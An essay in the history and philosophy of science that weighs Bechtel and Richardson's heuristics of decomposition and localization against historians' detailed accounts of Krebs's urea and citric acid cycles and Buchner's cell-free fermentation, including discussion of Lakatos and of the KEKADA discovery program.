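# Historians' Objections to Bechtel and Richardson's Case Histories of Localization

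## What did Bechtel and Richardson claim, and what is a rational reconstruction?

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson examine how scientists find out what goes on inside complicated systems such as cells and brains. They focus on the strategy of dividing what a system does into simpler operations, then looking for the parts that carry them out. They follow this strategy through episodes from biochemistry, genetics and brain science. MIT Press reissued the book in 2010 with a new introduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, several older lines of thought began to come together in the book as the "new mechanism", a movement in the philosophy of science concerned with how parts and their organization produce a phenomenon.

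Historians have used notebooks, published debates and institutional records to study some of the same episodes, including Hans Krebs and Eduard Buchner's work on the chemistry of the cell and Franz Joseph Gall, Pierre Flourens and Paul Broca's work on the brain. Their accounts are longer and less orderly than the philosophers'. Some of the differences are small, such as a missing colleague or a skipped year, but others, if the historians are right, mean that a scientist did not reason in the way the case is supposed to illustrate.

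Some interpretability researchers, who try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it, have also read about these episodes. They study a system that nobody designed part by part, and like nineteenth-century physiologists, they often disable a component and see what the system can no longer do. They might learn what to expect from earlier attempts to assign functions to parts of brains and cells, if those attempts went as the philosophers describe.

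### Why scientists need rules of thumb

The logical positivists, who dominated the philosophy of science in the middle of the twentieth century, separated the justification of a theory from its discovery. They thought that logic could assess a finished theory, but that how anyone came to think of it was a matter for psychologists. Hans Reichenbach wrote that "the act of discovery escapes logical analysis", and Karl Popper, who disagreed with the positivists about much else, kept the division. Bechtel and Richardson reject it in their opening chapter, *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*. They treat discovery as problem solving, and scientific problem solving as a special case of how people approach any hard problem.

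Bechtel and Richardson take their account of problems from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence. A problem has a starting state, a goal, a set of permitted moves and some limits on what counts as a solution. If each step offers *M* moves and a solution takes *n* steps, there are *M*ⁿ paths to search. A chess game of 60 moves with 30 options at each has 30⁶⁰ paths, or roughly 10⁸⁸, and no player considers more than a tiny fraction of them. People have limited memory, attention and patience, which Simon called bounded rationality, so they search only where they expect to find a solution. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for deciding where to look, and using one always involves assuming something about what the solution will be like.

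Science is harder than chess in one respect, because scientists often do not know what the possible moves are or what would count as success. They must impose some structure on the problem before they can start. Bechtel and Richardson borrow an illustration from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Suppose someone wants to predict a population's genetic make-up from its make-up at an earlier time, using ten genes with two variants each. If the genes are inherited independently, ten numbers describe the population, one frequency for each gene. If genes tend to be inherited together, one must follow all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of variants, which requires 1,023 independent frequencies because the frequencies sum to 1. Assuming independence makes the problem manageable, whether or not the assumption is true.

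A heuristic therefore fails systematically, in cases where its assumption is false. Two early computer programs show the trade-off. DENDRAL identified organic molecules from laboratory measurements. Its programmers had built in knowledge of which chemical structures are possible, so it worked quickly and well, but only on organic molecules. BACON looked for numerical laws in data from any field and recovered Boyle's law from Boyle's own figures, but it could find only laws of certain mathematical forms. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, describes heuristics as fallible, systematically biased and efficient.

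### Decomposition, localization and a humming radio

Bechtel and Richardson study heuristics that scientists use in searching for mechanistic explanations. A mechanistic explanation shows how a system's behaviour results from what its parts do and how they interact. *Decomposition* means dividing what a system does into simpler operations that together produce it. Scientists who do this assume, at least at first, that the operations are few and affect one another little, so that their effects add up or follow in sequence. *Localization* means assigning an operation to a particular part of the system. That part may be scattered through the system, and a scientist may have evidence that it exists before finding it. But anyone who localizes an operation is committed to the claim that something in the system really performs it.

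Both heuristics presuppose that a system is what Simon called nearly decomposable, meaning that what happens inside each part depends more on that part's own workings than on the other parts. Researchers often don't know in advance whether a system is like this. They find out by assuming it is and seeing how well the resulting explanation fits.

Researchers can guess which operations the task requires and then look for parts that perform them, or they can start from the parts. Those who start from the parts need a way to disturb them, because a system that runs smoothly reveals little about how it is put together. They remove or poison a part and look for a deficit, or stimulate it and look for an excess.

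The psychologist Richard Gregory gave a well-known warning about the first method. If you take a resistor out of a radio, the radio may begin to hum. That observation is accurate and repeatable, but someone who knew nothing about radios might wrongly conclude from it that the resistor was a hum suppressor. This conclusion is a case of *direct localization*, which means assigning a whole activity of the system to one part. Here the activity is keeping quiet between sounds, and the investigator assigns all of it to the resistor because removing the resistor stopped it.

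We can take Gregory's example further. Suppose the resistor holds an amplifier's input at a steady voltage, and that without it the input drifts and picks up hum from the mains wiring. To explain this, an engineer first divides the radio's work into selecting a station, recovering the sound signal from the radio wave, amplifying the signal and driving the loudspeaker. The engineer then assigns these operations to the tuning circuit, the detector, the amplifier and the loudspeaker. This is *complex localization*, which assigns several operations to several parts that together produce the activity. In this explanation the resistor only keeps the amplifier's input steady. No part has the job of suppressing hum, because the hum is what an amplifier of that design produces when nothing holds its input steady.

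So far the engineer could test each stage alone on a bench and learn what it does. Bechtel and Richardson call such an arrangement a component system. Its organization affects what the whole radio does, but each part's behaviour depends mainly on its own make-up. Now suppose that the radio also feeds a signal from the detector back to the earlier stages, turning their amplification down when a station comes in strongly. An early stage tested on the bench may then show an amplification that it never has in the working radio. This is a step towards an *integrated system*, whose organization largely determines what each part does, so that nobody can understand the parts in isolation. The radio is only slightly integrated, since a resistor keeps its resistance wherever one puts it. Living things are much more integrated. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's usable energy, descend from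 free-living organisms, yet nobody can now explain how they work without reference to the cell around them.

Integration is also easy to miss because people like to trace a process one step at a time. Bechtel points out in *Organization and Biological Mechanisms* that biochemists draw fermentation as a straight line from sugar to alcohol, with some reactions off to the side. Those side reactions often form cycles that link one stage of the main pathway to another.

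Bechtel and Richardson leave open the disputed question of whether nature is mostly decomposable. Simon argued that it is, using a story about two watchmakers who each build watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces and loses only the current one at each interruption. Tempus loses the whole watch, because nothing holds together until all the parts are in place. Simon reasoned that evolution should likewise produce complex organisms more readily from stable units. The biologist Richard Levins and the philosopher William Wimsatt replied that parts go on evolving after they come together, specializing, adapting to one another and losing their independence. The story is therefore a much better guide to how complex systems may arise than to what they are like afterwards.

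Bechtel and Richardson describe two ways the search can fail. A scientist may be right that a system has separable parts but wrong about which they are or what they do. Or the system may have no parts that one can usefully separate, in which case a better list of parts will not help. Ylikoski explains why it can still be useful to start with a hypothesis that is probably too simple. A simple hypothesis can fail in only a few ways, so the researcher can learn from its failure where to look next. This is harder with a complicated hypothesis because it can fail in so many ways. Even a correct direct localization leaves most of the work undone, because it identifies which part produces an effect but doesn't explain how.

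### Which episodes illustrate which stage

The order of the chapters follows this reasoning. Bechtel and Richardson (2010), in *Discovering complexity*, distribute their main episodes as follows.

| Chapter | Stage of inquiry | Episodes or topics |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Deciding whether control lies in the environment or within the system | The cell as the place where respiration happens |
| 4 | Direct localization | Phrenology and the localization of functions in the brain; competing models of cellular respiration |
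| 5 | Rejection of mechanism | Flourens on the unity of the nervous system; the vitalists' opposition to mechanistic physiology |
| 6 | Complex localization | Headings give two kinds of constraint, top-down and bottom-up, and no episodes |
| 7 | Integrated mechanisms | Fermentation, first as the work of one agent (zymase), then as a linear chain of reactions, then as an integrated system |
| 8 | Redescribing the phenomenon | Classical genetics, developmental genetics and the "one gene, one enzyme" hypothesis |

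The book arranges its cases by stage rather than by date, so phrenology, from the early nineteenth century, shares a chapter with twentieth-century models of respiration. Fermentation passes through more stages within a single chapter than any other episode, from direct localization to integration, so the argument depends heavily on it. Chapter 9 covers networks, including parallel distributed processing, an approach to cognition that uses many simple connected units and is an ancestor of today's neural networks. Its last section is titled "Mechanistic Explanations without Functional Decomposition and Localization", so Bechtel and Richardson evidently did not think their two heuristics would work for every system.

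### Lakatos and the footnotes

An account that makes a past episode look reasonable is usually called a rational reconstruction. The phrase is older than Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, but debates about the history of science generally go back to his 1971 essay *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*. Lakatos argued that nobody can write the history of science without some view, stated or unstated, of what makes a scientific change rational. Historians who think science generalizes from facts will look for careful observations, and followers of Popper will look for bold theories and the experiments that refuted them. Lakatos called whatever the chosen view can explain as rational "internal history", and the rest, which psychologists and sociologists may explain, "external history". In the version of the essay reprinted in *Methodology of Scientific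 Research Programmes*, he says the history of science "is always richer than its rational reconstruction", but that the reconstruction comes first.

Lakatos gave a more exact account in a later postscript. To explain why astronomers came to accept one theory over another, a historian needs a premise of appraisal, that the accepted theory was better at the time, and a psychological premise, that scientists accept the better theory, other things being equal. Lakatos used "rational reconstruction" to mean explaining scientific change with a premise of the first kind.

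That definition doesn't require anyone to alter the facts, but Lakatos went further in the essay. Internal history, he wrote, may sometimes be a "radically improved version" of events. Niels Bohr may not have thought of electron spin in 1913, yet Lakatos wanted the historian to include it in Bohr's programme because it fitted the original outline. He also suggested that the main text might follow the reconstruction, with footnotes recording where actual history had "misbehaved". Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, answered that a historian would not put a report known to be false into the narrative, with or without a footnote. Lakatos later described his suggestion about footnotes as a rather unsuccessful joke and said that he had written in this way only once, in a work on mathematics.

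Schindler, in *Beyond footnotes*, finds at least one more occasion when Lakatos distorted the history. Lakatos portrayed the chemist William Prout as knowing that the measured atomic weight of chlorine was 35.5 and still holding out for 36, but acknowledged in a footnote that Prout believed the value was 36. Schindler thinks the distortion is minor, and insists that one can look for the logic of an episode while remaining truthful about what happened. That seems right, so "rational reconstruction" need not be a term of abuse. Nanay (2010), in *Rational Reconstruction Reconsidered*, gives another reason to tolerate the practice. He thinks one can legitimately describe the history of scientific thought without discussing individual scientists, even though everything in that history depends on what individuals actually did and why.

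In a looser sense that suits Bechtel and Richardson's cases, a rational reconstruction is an account of a past episode as a sequence of reasonable steps, leaving out whatever does not bear on the reasoning. Lakatos was concerned with "disembodied" knowledge, and held that a scientist's beliefs and personality had no place in internal history. Bechtel and Richardson are concerned with strategies that people use because their minds are limited, and they intend their descriptions as faithful approximations of human thinking. If a notebook shows that a scientist reasoned differently from the reconstruction, Lakatos could put the fact in a footnote, but Bechtel and Richardson would have to treat it as evidence about their subject.

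### Four ways to simplify a story

Bechtel and Richardson call their model an "idealized description" that largely sets aside individual eccentricities and social circumstances. They add that a full account would need both, since Galileo's skill at grinding lenses affected the fate of his theory and the French wine industry gave Pasteur opportunities that shaped his research. An *idealization*, in this sense, is a deliberate and acknowledged simplification made for a stated purpose, as when physicists ignore friction.

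A story about the past can depart from the record in several ways, and whether a departure does harm depends partly on its kind. Here are four kinds, with examples about an imaginary chemist who discovers why a red dye fades.

- *Omission* is leaving out people, experiments or circumstances: the account never mentions the assistant who prepared every sample.
- *Compression* is presenting a long or interrupted development as a short, direct one: six years of work, two of them spent on a different dye, become "a series of experiments".
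- *Reordering* is giving events or reasons in a sequence they did not have: a test that the chemist ran to check the theory appears as the observation that first suggested it.
- *Anachronism* is describing past scientists by questions or categories that came later: the chemist, who died in 1790, is said to have been looking for the molecular structure of the dye.

Any of these can be an idealization if the writer acknowledges it and the purpose allows it. Bechtel and Richardson, however, acknowledge only omitting quirks and social setting. That would not excuse changing the order of events or attributing to a scientist a question that only later scientists asked. These would be serious faults because their scheme is largely about order: a simple hypothesis comes first, it fails, and the failure leads to a more complex one. A writer who rearranged an episode could produce that pattern by accident.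 Omitting a quirk, such as a chemist's bad temper, would be unlikely to produce it unless the quirk was the reason for the next experiment.

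## What do Krebs's notebooks show that a short account leaves out?

Hans Krebs, a German-born biochemist, worked out two of the best-known sets of reactions in living things. In 1932, he and an assistant, Kurt Henseleit, explained how the liver makes urea, the compound in which mammals excrete most of their waste nitrogen. In 1937, he and William Johnson proposed the citric acid cycle, often called the Krebs cycle, which completes the breakdown of food in cells. The historian Frederic Holmes reconstructed both discoveries from laboratory notebooks and years of conversations with Krebs.

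These discoveries test *Discovering Complexity* less directly than the other episodes do. None of the book's chapter or section headings mentions Krebs, urea or citric acid. But Bechtel later told the story of the citric acid cycle in about a page of *Biological Mechanisms*, and one can compare that page with what Holmes found in the notebooks.

An objection to short accounts of Krebs's reasoning can be inferred from Holmes's histories, but Holmes did not make it against Bechtel and Richardson. Holmes and Bechtel were not opponents. In 1986 Bechtel edited a volume on how scientific disciplines come together, and Holmes contributed a paper on how biochemists came to see metabolism as a series of intermediate reactions. Bechtel built on that paper in his own chapter to explain how biochemistry became a distinct field, and he quoted from it again when he wrote about the citric acid cycle.

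### How the liver makes urea

By 1931 physiologists knew that the liver makes urea, a molecule with one carbon atom and two nitrogen atoms, and they had several theories about the steps. Krebs approached the problem with a technique he had learned in Otto Warburg's laboratory, where he began work in 1926. Warburg cut fresh tissue into slices thin enough for oxygen to reach the cells inside. He kept the slices alive in a closed vessel and used a manometer, a kind of pressure gauge, to measure the gas they took up or gave off. An experimenter could add a substance to the solution and measure how much it changed the rate of a reaction.

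Holmes (1998), in *Der historische Ursprung des Krebs-Cyclus* ("The Historical Origin of the Krebs Cycle"), explains why the technique suited Krebs. Krebs did not know enough organic chemistry to work out the mechanisms of possible reactions. Instead, he took ideas from the current literature and tested them quickly, without dwelling on which were theoretically likely. In nine months he went from routine tests of older theories to the solution.

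The turning point was an experiment with ornithine, an amino acid that proteins do not normally contain. Holmes reports in *Historians and Contemporary Scientific Biography* that, in 1973, Krebs recalled measuring the rate of urea production under many conditions, including mixtures of amino acids with ammonium ions (the form most ammonia takes in water). The rate was exceptionally high when both ornithine and ammonium were present. Krebs added that the interpretation "was not at once obvious".

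Ornithine could have supplied nitrogen for the urea, or it could have acted as a catalyst, speeding up the reaction without being used up. Kulkarni and Simon (1990), in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, describe a test that can help decide, in which the experimenter adds only a little ornithine and sees whether the liver still makes a lot of urea. A molecule of ornithine contains two nitrogen atoms, enough for one molecule of urea. If the tissue produces many more molecules of urea than the experimenter added of ornithine, most of the nitrogen must come from somewhere else.

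But how could ornithine take part in the reaction and still be there at the end? Biochemists had known since 1904 that an enzyme called arginase splits another amino acid, arginine, into ornithine and urea. If the liver could also turn ornithine back into arginine, using ammonia and carbon dioxide, the same ornithine could go round again and again. In its three-step form the scheme is:

1. ornithine + ammonia + carbon dioxide → citrulline + water
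2. citrulline + ammonia → arginine + water
3. arginine + water → ornithine + urea

Ornithine, citrulline and arginine each appear once on the left and once on the right, so they cancel when one adds the three reactions together. What remains is

2 NH₃ + CO₂ → CO(NH₂)₂ + H₂O,

or two molecules of ammonia and one of carbon dioxide making one of urea and one of water. Biochemists have since revised the details (the second nitrogen atom arrives by way of another amino acid, aspartic acid), but the outline has lasted.

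Krebs and Henseleit first published the scheme as two ordinary reactions, one turning ornithine into arginine and the other splitting arginine, and left readers to notice that the second regenerated the ornithine. Citrulline, which a chemist had found in watermelon juice and described only in 1930, was soon added as an intermediate between ornithine and arginine. Krebs did not draw a circle or use the German word *Zyklus*. He wrote of the *Kreislauf*, or circulation, of ornithine, borrowing a term that the biochemist Otto Meyerhof had used for lactic acid, and English-speaking biochemists translated it as "ornithine cycle". Holmes thinks this helps to explain why Krebs never believed that he had found a new general concept. Krebs and Henseleit discovered a metabolic cycle in 1932, but it would be an anachronism to suppose that they were looking for one.

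### Why did Krebs try ornithine?

When Krebs wrote his 1973 account, he did not have the full record of the experiments. Henseleit had carried out many of them, and his widow still had the notebook. Krebs recovered it from her in 1978, two years after Holmes began interviewing him, and he and Holmes went through it together that August.

Holmes noticed that ornithine turned up abruptly. The experiments just before it tested substances from the breakdown of carbohydrates, so the work seemed to be moving away from amino acids. When Holmes first asked Krebs what had drawn his attention to ornithine, Krebs could think of nothing in particular. He said that they had been testing "all sorts of substances" to see which sped up or slowed down the reaction. The order of the tests might have depended on which amino acids they had in stock and which they had to send for.

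Holmes was not convinced, because the notebook did not look like a broad survey. Krebs had concentrated on a few substances, especially the most common amino acids, and varied the conditions. He also recorded that the ornithine came from the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. Holmes obtained the company's 1932 catalogue and found that ornithine was one of the most expensive amino acids it sold. Krebs had very little money, and there were many cheaper amino acids that he had not yet tried.

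Holmes therefore looked for a reason Krebs might have had for using ornithine. Krebs had told him that he had briefly considered whether urea might take one of its nitrogen atoms from ammonia and the other directly from an amino acid. Ornithine has one more nitrogen atom than most amino acids, which would have made it an attractive candidate. On this reading, Krebs bought ornithine to test a hypothesis, and the result was so striking that it overshadowed the reason for the experiment.

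Holmes published this as a conjecture and said that Krebs disagreed. In June 1980 Krebs wrote to him that the paper had made him think "again and again" about how his mind had been working in 1932. He still believed that no particular hunch had led him to ornithine, and that what he could buy had limited what he could test. They met again in July without settling the matter. When Holmes wrote his book on Krebs, he decided that the evidence was too weak for him to overrule Krebs's memory. A small sample of ornithine might have become available for some forgotten reason, or Krebs might have had a different motive for getting it. Holmes left the question open, as an example of what he called "historical indeterminism".

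Holmes's caution seems right. Ornithine was expensive, so Krebs probably didn't buy it without a reason, but he may have used a gift or a leftover sample. Biochemists already knew that arginase produces ornithine and urea together, so anyone working on urea had some reason to be curious about ornithine.

The disagreement matters for a theory of discovery. If Krebs remembered correctly, the decisive experiment was part of a search for anything that affected the rate, and the reasoning about ornithine came afterwards. If Holmes's conjecture is correct, Krebs had already divided the making of urea into two operations, one for each nitrogen atom, and chose ornithine with that division in mind, which would make the episode a neat example of decomposition. Krebs acts reasonably in both accounts, and the surviving documents are compatible with both. A philosopher could therefore tell Holmes's version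 without contradicting the notebook, and leave out that Krebs himself rejected it.

Short accounts also tend to leave out Henseleit, who was the first to observe the ornithine effect. Krebs recognized the experiment at once when he saw it in the notebook, but he could not remember where he had been or how he had felt when Henseleit observed the effect. Leaving out an assistant need not distort the reasoning, but if Henseleit had any say in what to test next, a short account credits Krebs alone with a strategy that both men worked out.

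Scientists often simplify the history of their own work before any philosopher writes about it. Holmes also studied the experiment with which Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl showed in 1957 how DNA copies itself. Meselson and Stahl recalled that their second and third attempts worked so well that they renumbered them 1 and 2. Meselson remembered mixing up the tubes in the failed attempt and seeing three bands on the film, but Holmes found no film with three bands among those that survived. The centrifuge log confirmed much of what Meselson remembered, and without his testimony nobody would have known there was anything to look for, so Holmes did not conclude that one should always trust documents over memories. But he grew warier of memory after a colleague interviewed him about his own career and he could not recall any events from one year of graduate school.

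### Four years on the way to the citric acid cycle

The citric acid cycle is a better test of short accounts because Bechtel wrote one. He begins with the Swedish biochemist Torsten Thunberg, who was trying to find out how cells break down food by removing hydrogen from it. Thunberg mixed possible intermediates with tissue extracts and a dye, methylene blue, which loses its colour when it takes up hydrogen. By 1920 he could arrange several acids in a sequence:

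succinic → fumaric → malic → oxaloacetic → pyruvic → acetic.

There he got stuck, because acetic acid cannot give up two hydrogen atoms in the way the earlier acids could. Thunberg suggested that two molecules of acetic acid each lose one hydrogen atom and join together:

2 CH₃COOH → HOOC–CH₂–CH₂–COOH + H₂.

The product is succinic acid, the first acid in the sequence, so the pathway closes into a loop. Bechtel then says that biochemists did much research on the intermediates until Krebs and Johnson published their own cycle in 1937. In that cycle, oxaloacetic acid combines with a compound that Krebs called "triose" to make citric acid, which a series of reactions turns into succinic acid.

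Bechtel's account is better on one important point than the one Krebs's colleagues gave. Hans Kornberg and Derek Williamson wrote in their memoir of Krebs that biochemists had previously thought of metabolic pathways as straight or branched, and that the idea of a cycle was surprisingly new. Holmes expected to find the origin of that insight in the notebooks, but it was not there. Other biochemists had proposed versions of Thunberg's loop in the early 1920s, and by 1930 they had evidence for every reaction in it except the joining of two molecules of acetic acid. When Krebs entered the field, people were already arguing about the loop in print.

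Bechtel passes over how Krebs got from the old cycle to the new one. Krebs began in Freiburg in February 1933 by testing whether the substances in Thunberg's scheme increased tissue respiration or produced what the scheme predicted. He soon moved on to a Dutch biochemist's theory about fatty acids, then to butyric acid, then to acetic and pyruvic acids. None of this gave a decisive result. In April a Nazi civil service law forced him out of his laboratory. Frederick Gowland Hopkins offered him a place in Cambridge, where Krebs took up the same problems in June.

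That summer Krebs worked on citric acid. Biochemists had long known that it stimulates respiration, but nobody could connect its breakdown with the other reactions. Krebs thought of several possible connections, but his experiments did not seem to support them. By December he was stuck, and he later compared this to running into a wall. He spent most of the next two years working on amino acids and related compounds, with considerable success. He returned to the problem in 1936, after moving to Sheffield.

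When he returned, he was looking for something other than a cycle. He had become interested in dismutations, reactions in which one molecule is oxidized while another is reduced, so that oxidation can go on without oxygen. For example,

fumaric acid + lactic acid → succinic acid + pyruvic acid.

In this reaction, lactic acid loses two hydrogen atoms and fumaric acid gains them. Other biochemists had recently worked out the pathway by which cells begin to break down sugar. It includes two reactions of this type, and Krebs hoped to extend the pattern to the later stages. In July 1936 he published a short article in *Nature* describing three such reactions. He considered the evidence for one of them convincing and proposed the other two tentatively. Holmes emphasizes that the new feature was a linear sequence of dismutations.

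The sequence became less clear as Krebs collected more evidence. That autumn he showed that animal tissue can make citric acid, but the rate was too low for a main pathway, so he treated it as a side reaction. He could not say how the tissue then broke down the citric acid. By the spring of 1937 he had good evidence for many separate reactions and had stopped trying to fit them into one scheme.

In the third week of April, Krebs read a short article by Carl Martius and Franz Knoop, who had worked out a route from citric acid to α-ketoglutaric acid. Known reactions led from there to succinic acid and then to oxaloacetic acid. Krebs had already found that tissue could make citric acid from oxaloacetic acid and pyruvic acid. Together, the two results formed a closed loop, so the formation of citric acid no longer looked like a side reaction.

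Within a few days Krebs and Johnson had confirmed the breakdown of citric acid in pigeon breast muscle, using inhibitors that stopped the process partway and made the intermediates accumulate. On 4 June Johnson found that oxaloacetic acid produced citric acid faster alone than with pyruvic acid, and Krebs gave up the idea that this step was a dismutation. Three days later Johnson added a small amount of citric acid to tissue and measured the extra oxygen that the tissue took up. Completely oxidizing one molecule of citric acid takes four and a half molecules of oxygen, but the tissue took up more than nine for each molecule added. The citric acid must have been helping to oxidize something else, as one would expect if the tissue kept regenerating it. Krebs quickly wrote a short paper and sent it to *Nature*.

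Krebs had read Martius and Knoop's article about six weeks earlier. He had been working on the problem on and off for four years and four months, but he searched intensively for a cycle only in those last weeks. He later described the discovery as a slow evolution over five years. Holmes found that even this description makes the work sound too continuous, because Krebs had pursued several separate lines of research with different aims.

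The notebooks support the main conclusion of Bechtel's account, that biochemists who proposed cycles were trying to complete a plausible pathway and attached no theoretical importance to the circular form. Krebs began to publish on the significance of metabolic cycles only in 1947, and Holmes says that Krebs thought deeply about cycles because he had found two of them, not the other way round.

Bechtel explains the citric acid cycle as an example of what happened when biochemists lined up their reactions and reached a substance they could not process in the same way. This describes Thunberg's difficulty with acetic acid well, but it does not fit Krebs's route to the cycle. Krebs tested Thunberg's cycle early, failed to get clear results, and spent more than a year on a linear alternative modelled on the breakdown of sugar. He came back to a cycle because of someone else's article about citric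 acid.

That order makes it hard to use Krebs to illustrate a progression from simple hypotheses to complex ones. The field as a whole fits the progression fairly well over several decades, since biochemists started with linear pathways and ended with cycles, but Krebs himself had a cyclic hypothesis before he had a linear one. Nanay's defence of histories that leave out individuals doesn't solve this problem, because Bechtel and Richardson explain the progression psychologically, so the order in which an individual had the ideas matters.

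### "Intelligible to reason"

Holmes drew a more general conclusion in "The Logic of Discovery in the Experimental Life Sciences", his chapter about Krebs's two cycles in *Biology and Epistemology*. According to Creath and Maienschein's summary in the same collection (2000), Holmes asked how far logical processes had led to the ornithine cycle. He found the process "intelligible to reason", though not logical in the strict sense that philosophers mean when they talk about the logic of propositions. Krebs moved back and forth between thinking and experimenting every day, and made small advances that later results could correct. Finding an idea and justifying it were closely linked at every step, and Holmes saw no sudden leap that could be called the discovery.

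Bechtel and Richardson could accept most of this, and differ from Holmes mainly in scale. They study how scientists propose explanatory models, find them inadequate and replace them, while Holmes studies each day's work at the bench. A scientist can have a good reason for each day's experiment without following any single strategy for four years. Krebs had a good reason for each change of direction on the way to the citric acid cycle, but the changes don't form a simple progression.

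Holmes did a great deal of reconstruction himself. He thought he could infer, from the sequence of experiments, some idea behind almost all of Krebs's tests on urea before the one with ornithine. His ornithine conjecture was also a rational reconstruction, and a good one. His practice was different because he showed the conjecture to Krebs, printed their disagreement, and gave up the claim when he decided that he could not support it.

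Krebs's notebooks show the risk in a short account that says one event caused another when several years separate them. A reader who doesn't know what happened in those years will naturally assume that the earlier event led to the later one, but in Krebs's case, including those years changes the explanation. The risk doesn't arise when a short account only reports that biochemists proposed a cyclic pathway in the 1920s and that Krebs found a better one in 1937, which remains true however much detail is added.

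### Programs that rediscover the urea cycle

If the process is intelligible to reason, someone might be able to write it as a program. Simon, whose account of problem solving Bechtel and Richardson adopted, tried to do so with the computer scientist Deepak Kulkarni. They first described their program, KEKADA, in 1988. They say in *The processes of scientific discovery* that Holmes's detailed history of the urea cycle made the work possible.

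Before each experiment, KEKADA sets an expected range for the result and treats anything outside it as a surprise. In one illustration from Kulkarni and Simon, the expected rate of urea production from liver slices with ornithine and ammonia is between 2 and 10 units. If the rate is 20, the program sets aside its current task and generates hypotheses about the surprise. It chooses one according to priorities that its programmers have set and proposes experiments to test it. It then adjusts its confidence in the hypothesis, unless another surprise interrupts the process.

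The program has several strategies for investigating a surprising effect. It can try to make the effect larger by changing the apparatus, or remove ingredients one at a time to see which are necessary. It can break a process into parts and test whether one of them behaves oddly, which is close to what Bechtel and Richardson mean by decomposition. It can also test how general the effect is by trying other substances of the same class, and it accepts or drops the generalization once more than three of them have fit or contradicted it.

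Kulkarni and Simon apply the program KEKADA to a problem that Krebs took up after urea. They give it the result that ornithine unexpectedly produces ammonia in kidney slices. By testing other substances, the program finds that amino acids in general have this effect. Krebs, working on the same problem, discovered that tissue combines glutamic acid with ammonia to make glutamine, which nobody had known to play a part in metabolism.

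These successes depend on what Kulkarni and Simon supplied. The user types in the result of every experiment, so the program never has to get an experiment on liver slices to work. Kulkarni and Simon took its strategies from records of scientists' behaviour, so a match with Krebs's behaviour is not independent confirmation. They answer this partly by running the program on other problems. Some of its strategies are general enough to apply to electric currents in coils of wire, but others are narrower, such as a rule for testing whether substance A turns into C by way of B, which applies only to the biochemistry of the early twentieth century. Kulkarni and Simon say that the program as it stood would not make a good experimental scientist.

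KEKADA also suits the discovery of the urea cycle much better than the discovery of the citric acid cycle. A surprising measurement led Krebs toward the urea cycle, and the program is built to respond to surprising measurements. With citric acid, he returned to a problem he had abandoned more than two years earlier, and the decisive stimulus was a journal article. KEKADA discards its previous goals after a surprising result and does not return to them.

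Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May later proposed a different model of the urea discovery and were rather critical of KEKADA. Simon wrote a reply defending his and Kulkarni's choices. A more recent project at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, *Discovery of the Urea Cycle*, ran from 2017 to 2023 and used a simulation called the Urea Modeler, written first in Prolog and later in Java. The researchers worked from new editions of both Krebs's and Henseleit's notebooks, so the reconstruction includes Henseleit's work. Besides reproducing the discovery, they wanted to study how the apparatus influenced the research, how Krebs and Henseleit found and corrected mistakes, and where their hypotheses came from.

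Programmers writing a simulation of this kind must make every step explicit, because the program will not run if one is missing. They therefore have to fill gaps that a historian can leave open. To include the first ornithine experiment, they need either a rule that selects ornithine or an instruction to try it. When KEKADA tests how general an effect is, it selects substances by cost and availability. Krebs himself explained the order of his experiments by availability, but a program that went by cost would not have reached ornithine for a long time, if the prices in the 1932 catalogue are a guide. A program could instead follow Holmes's conjecture and select ornithine for its extra nitrogen atom. Both programs could go on to produce the same experiments and the same cycle, so their success would not show why Krebs tried ornithine.

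## Did Buchner's cell-free extract settle what causes fermentation?

Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide:

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂.

For most of the nineteenth century, nobody could convincingly demonstrate fermentation without living yeast. In 1897 the German chemist Eduard Buchner did so with juice squeezed from crushed yeast cells, and in 1907 he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

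Bechtel and Richardson describe how explanations of fermentation changed from a single enzyme, which Buchner called zymase, to a linear chain of reactions and then to an integrated system with cycles and coenzymes (small molecules that an enzyme needs to work). Bechtel tells a similar story in more chemical detail in *Building Interlevel Theories*. In that account, Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb proposed the main linear chain in 1914, and biochemists discovered the integrated system in the 1930s.

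The historian Robert Kohler wrote *The background to Eduard Buchner's discovery of cell-free fermentation* (1971) and a 1972 article on the discovery's reception. Bechtel refers readers to the 1971 article, so the philosophers knew that a longer history existed. Indexers filed that article under the history of immunology as well as chemistry, which fits the medical origin of the yeast juice. Much of the longer history also appears in Buchner's own papers and in a book by the English biochemist Arthur Harden, who worked on yeast juice himself.

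### How sugar got into the yeast juice

The juice came out of medical research. Buchner's brother Hans, a bacteriologist in Munich, was trying to extract powerful disease-causing substances from bacteria. According to Harden's *Alcoholic Fermentation* (1914), the brothers found in 1893 that grinding with sand broke open even the smallest microbes. In 1896 they applied the method to yeast, hoping to make a preparation for treating patients. Hans's assistant, Martin Hahn, suggested mixing in kieselguhr, a powdery earth, and squeezing out the liquid in a hydraulic press.

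They used the juice in experiments on animals, but it spoiled quickly and the ordinary antiseptics were unsuitable, so they added sugar as a preservative. The mixture began to give off gas, and Eduard realized that it was fermenting without yeast cells.

Buchner was well prepared to notice fermentation. According to Schriefers's entry *Buchner, Eduard* in the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, he had studied it under the botanist Carl von Nägeli, and his first publication, in 1886, disputed Pasteur's claim that fermentation requires the absence of oxygen. But Schriefers adds that hardly anyone in the group at first thought of using the juice to produce fermentation.

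Bechtel writes that Buchner succeeded "accidentally", and leaves out Hans, Hahn and the medical purpose. The omission is fairly harmless, because Buchner's reason for adding the sugar did not affect what he could infer from the bubbles.

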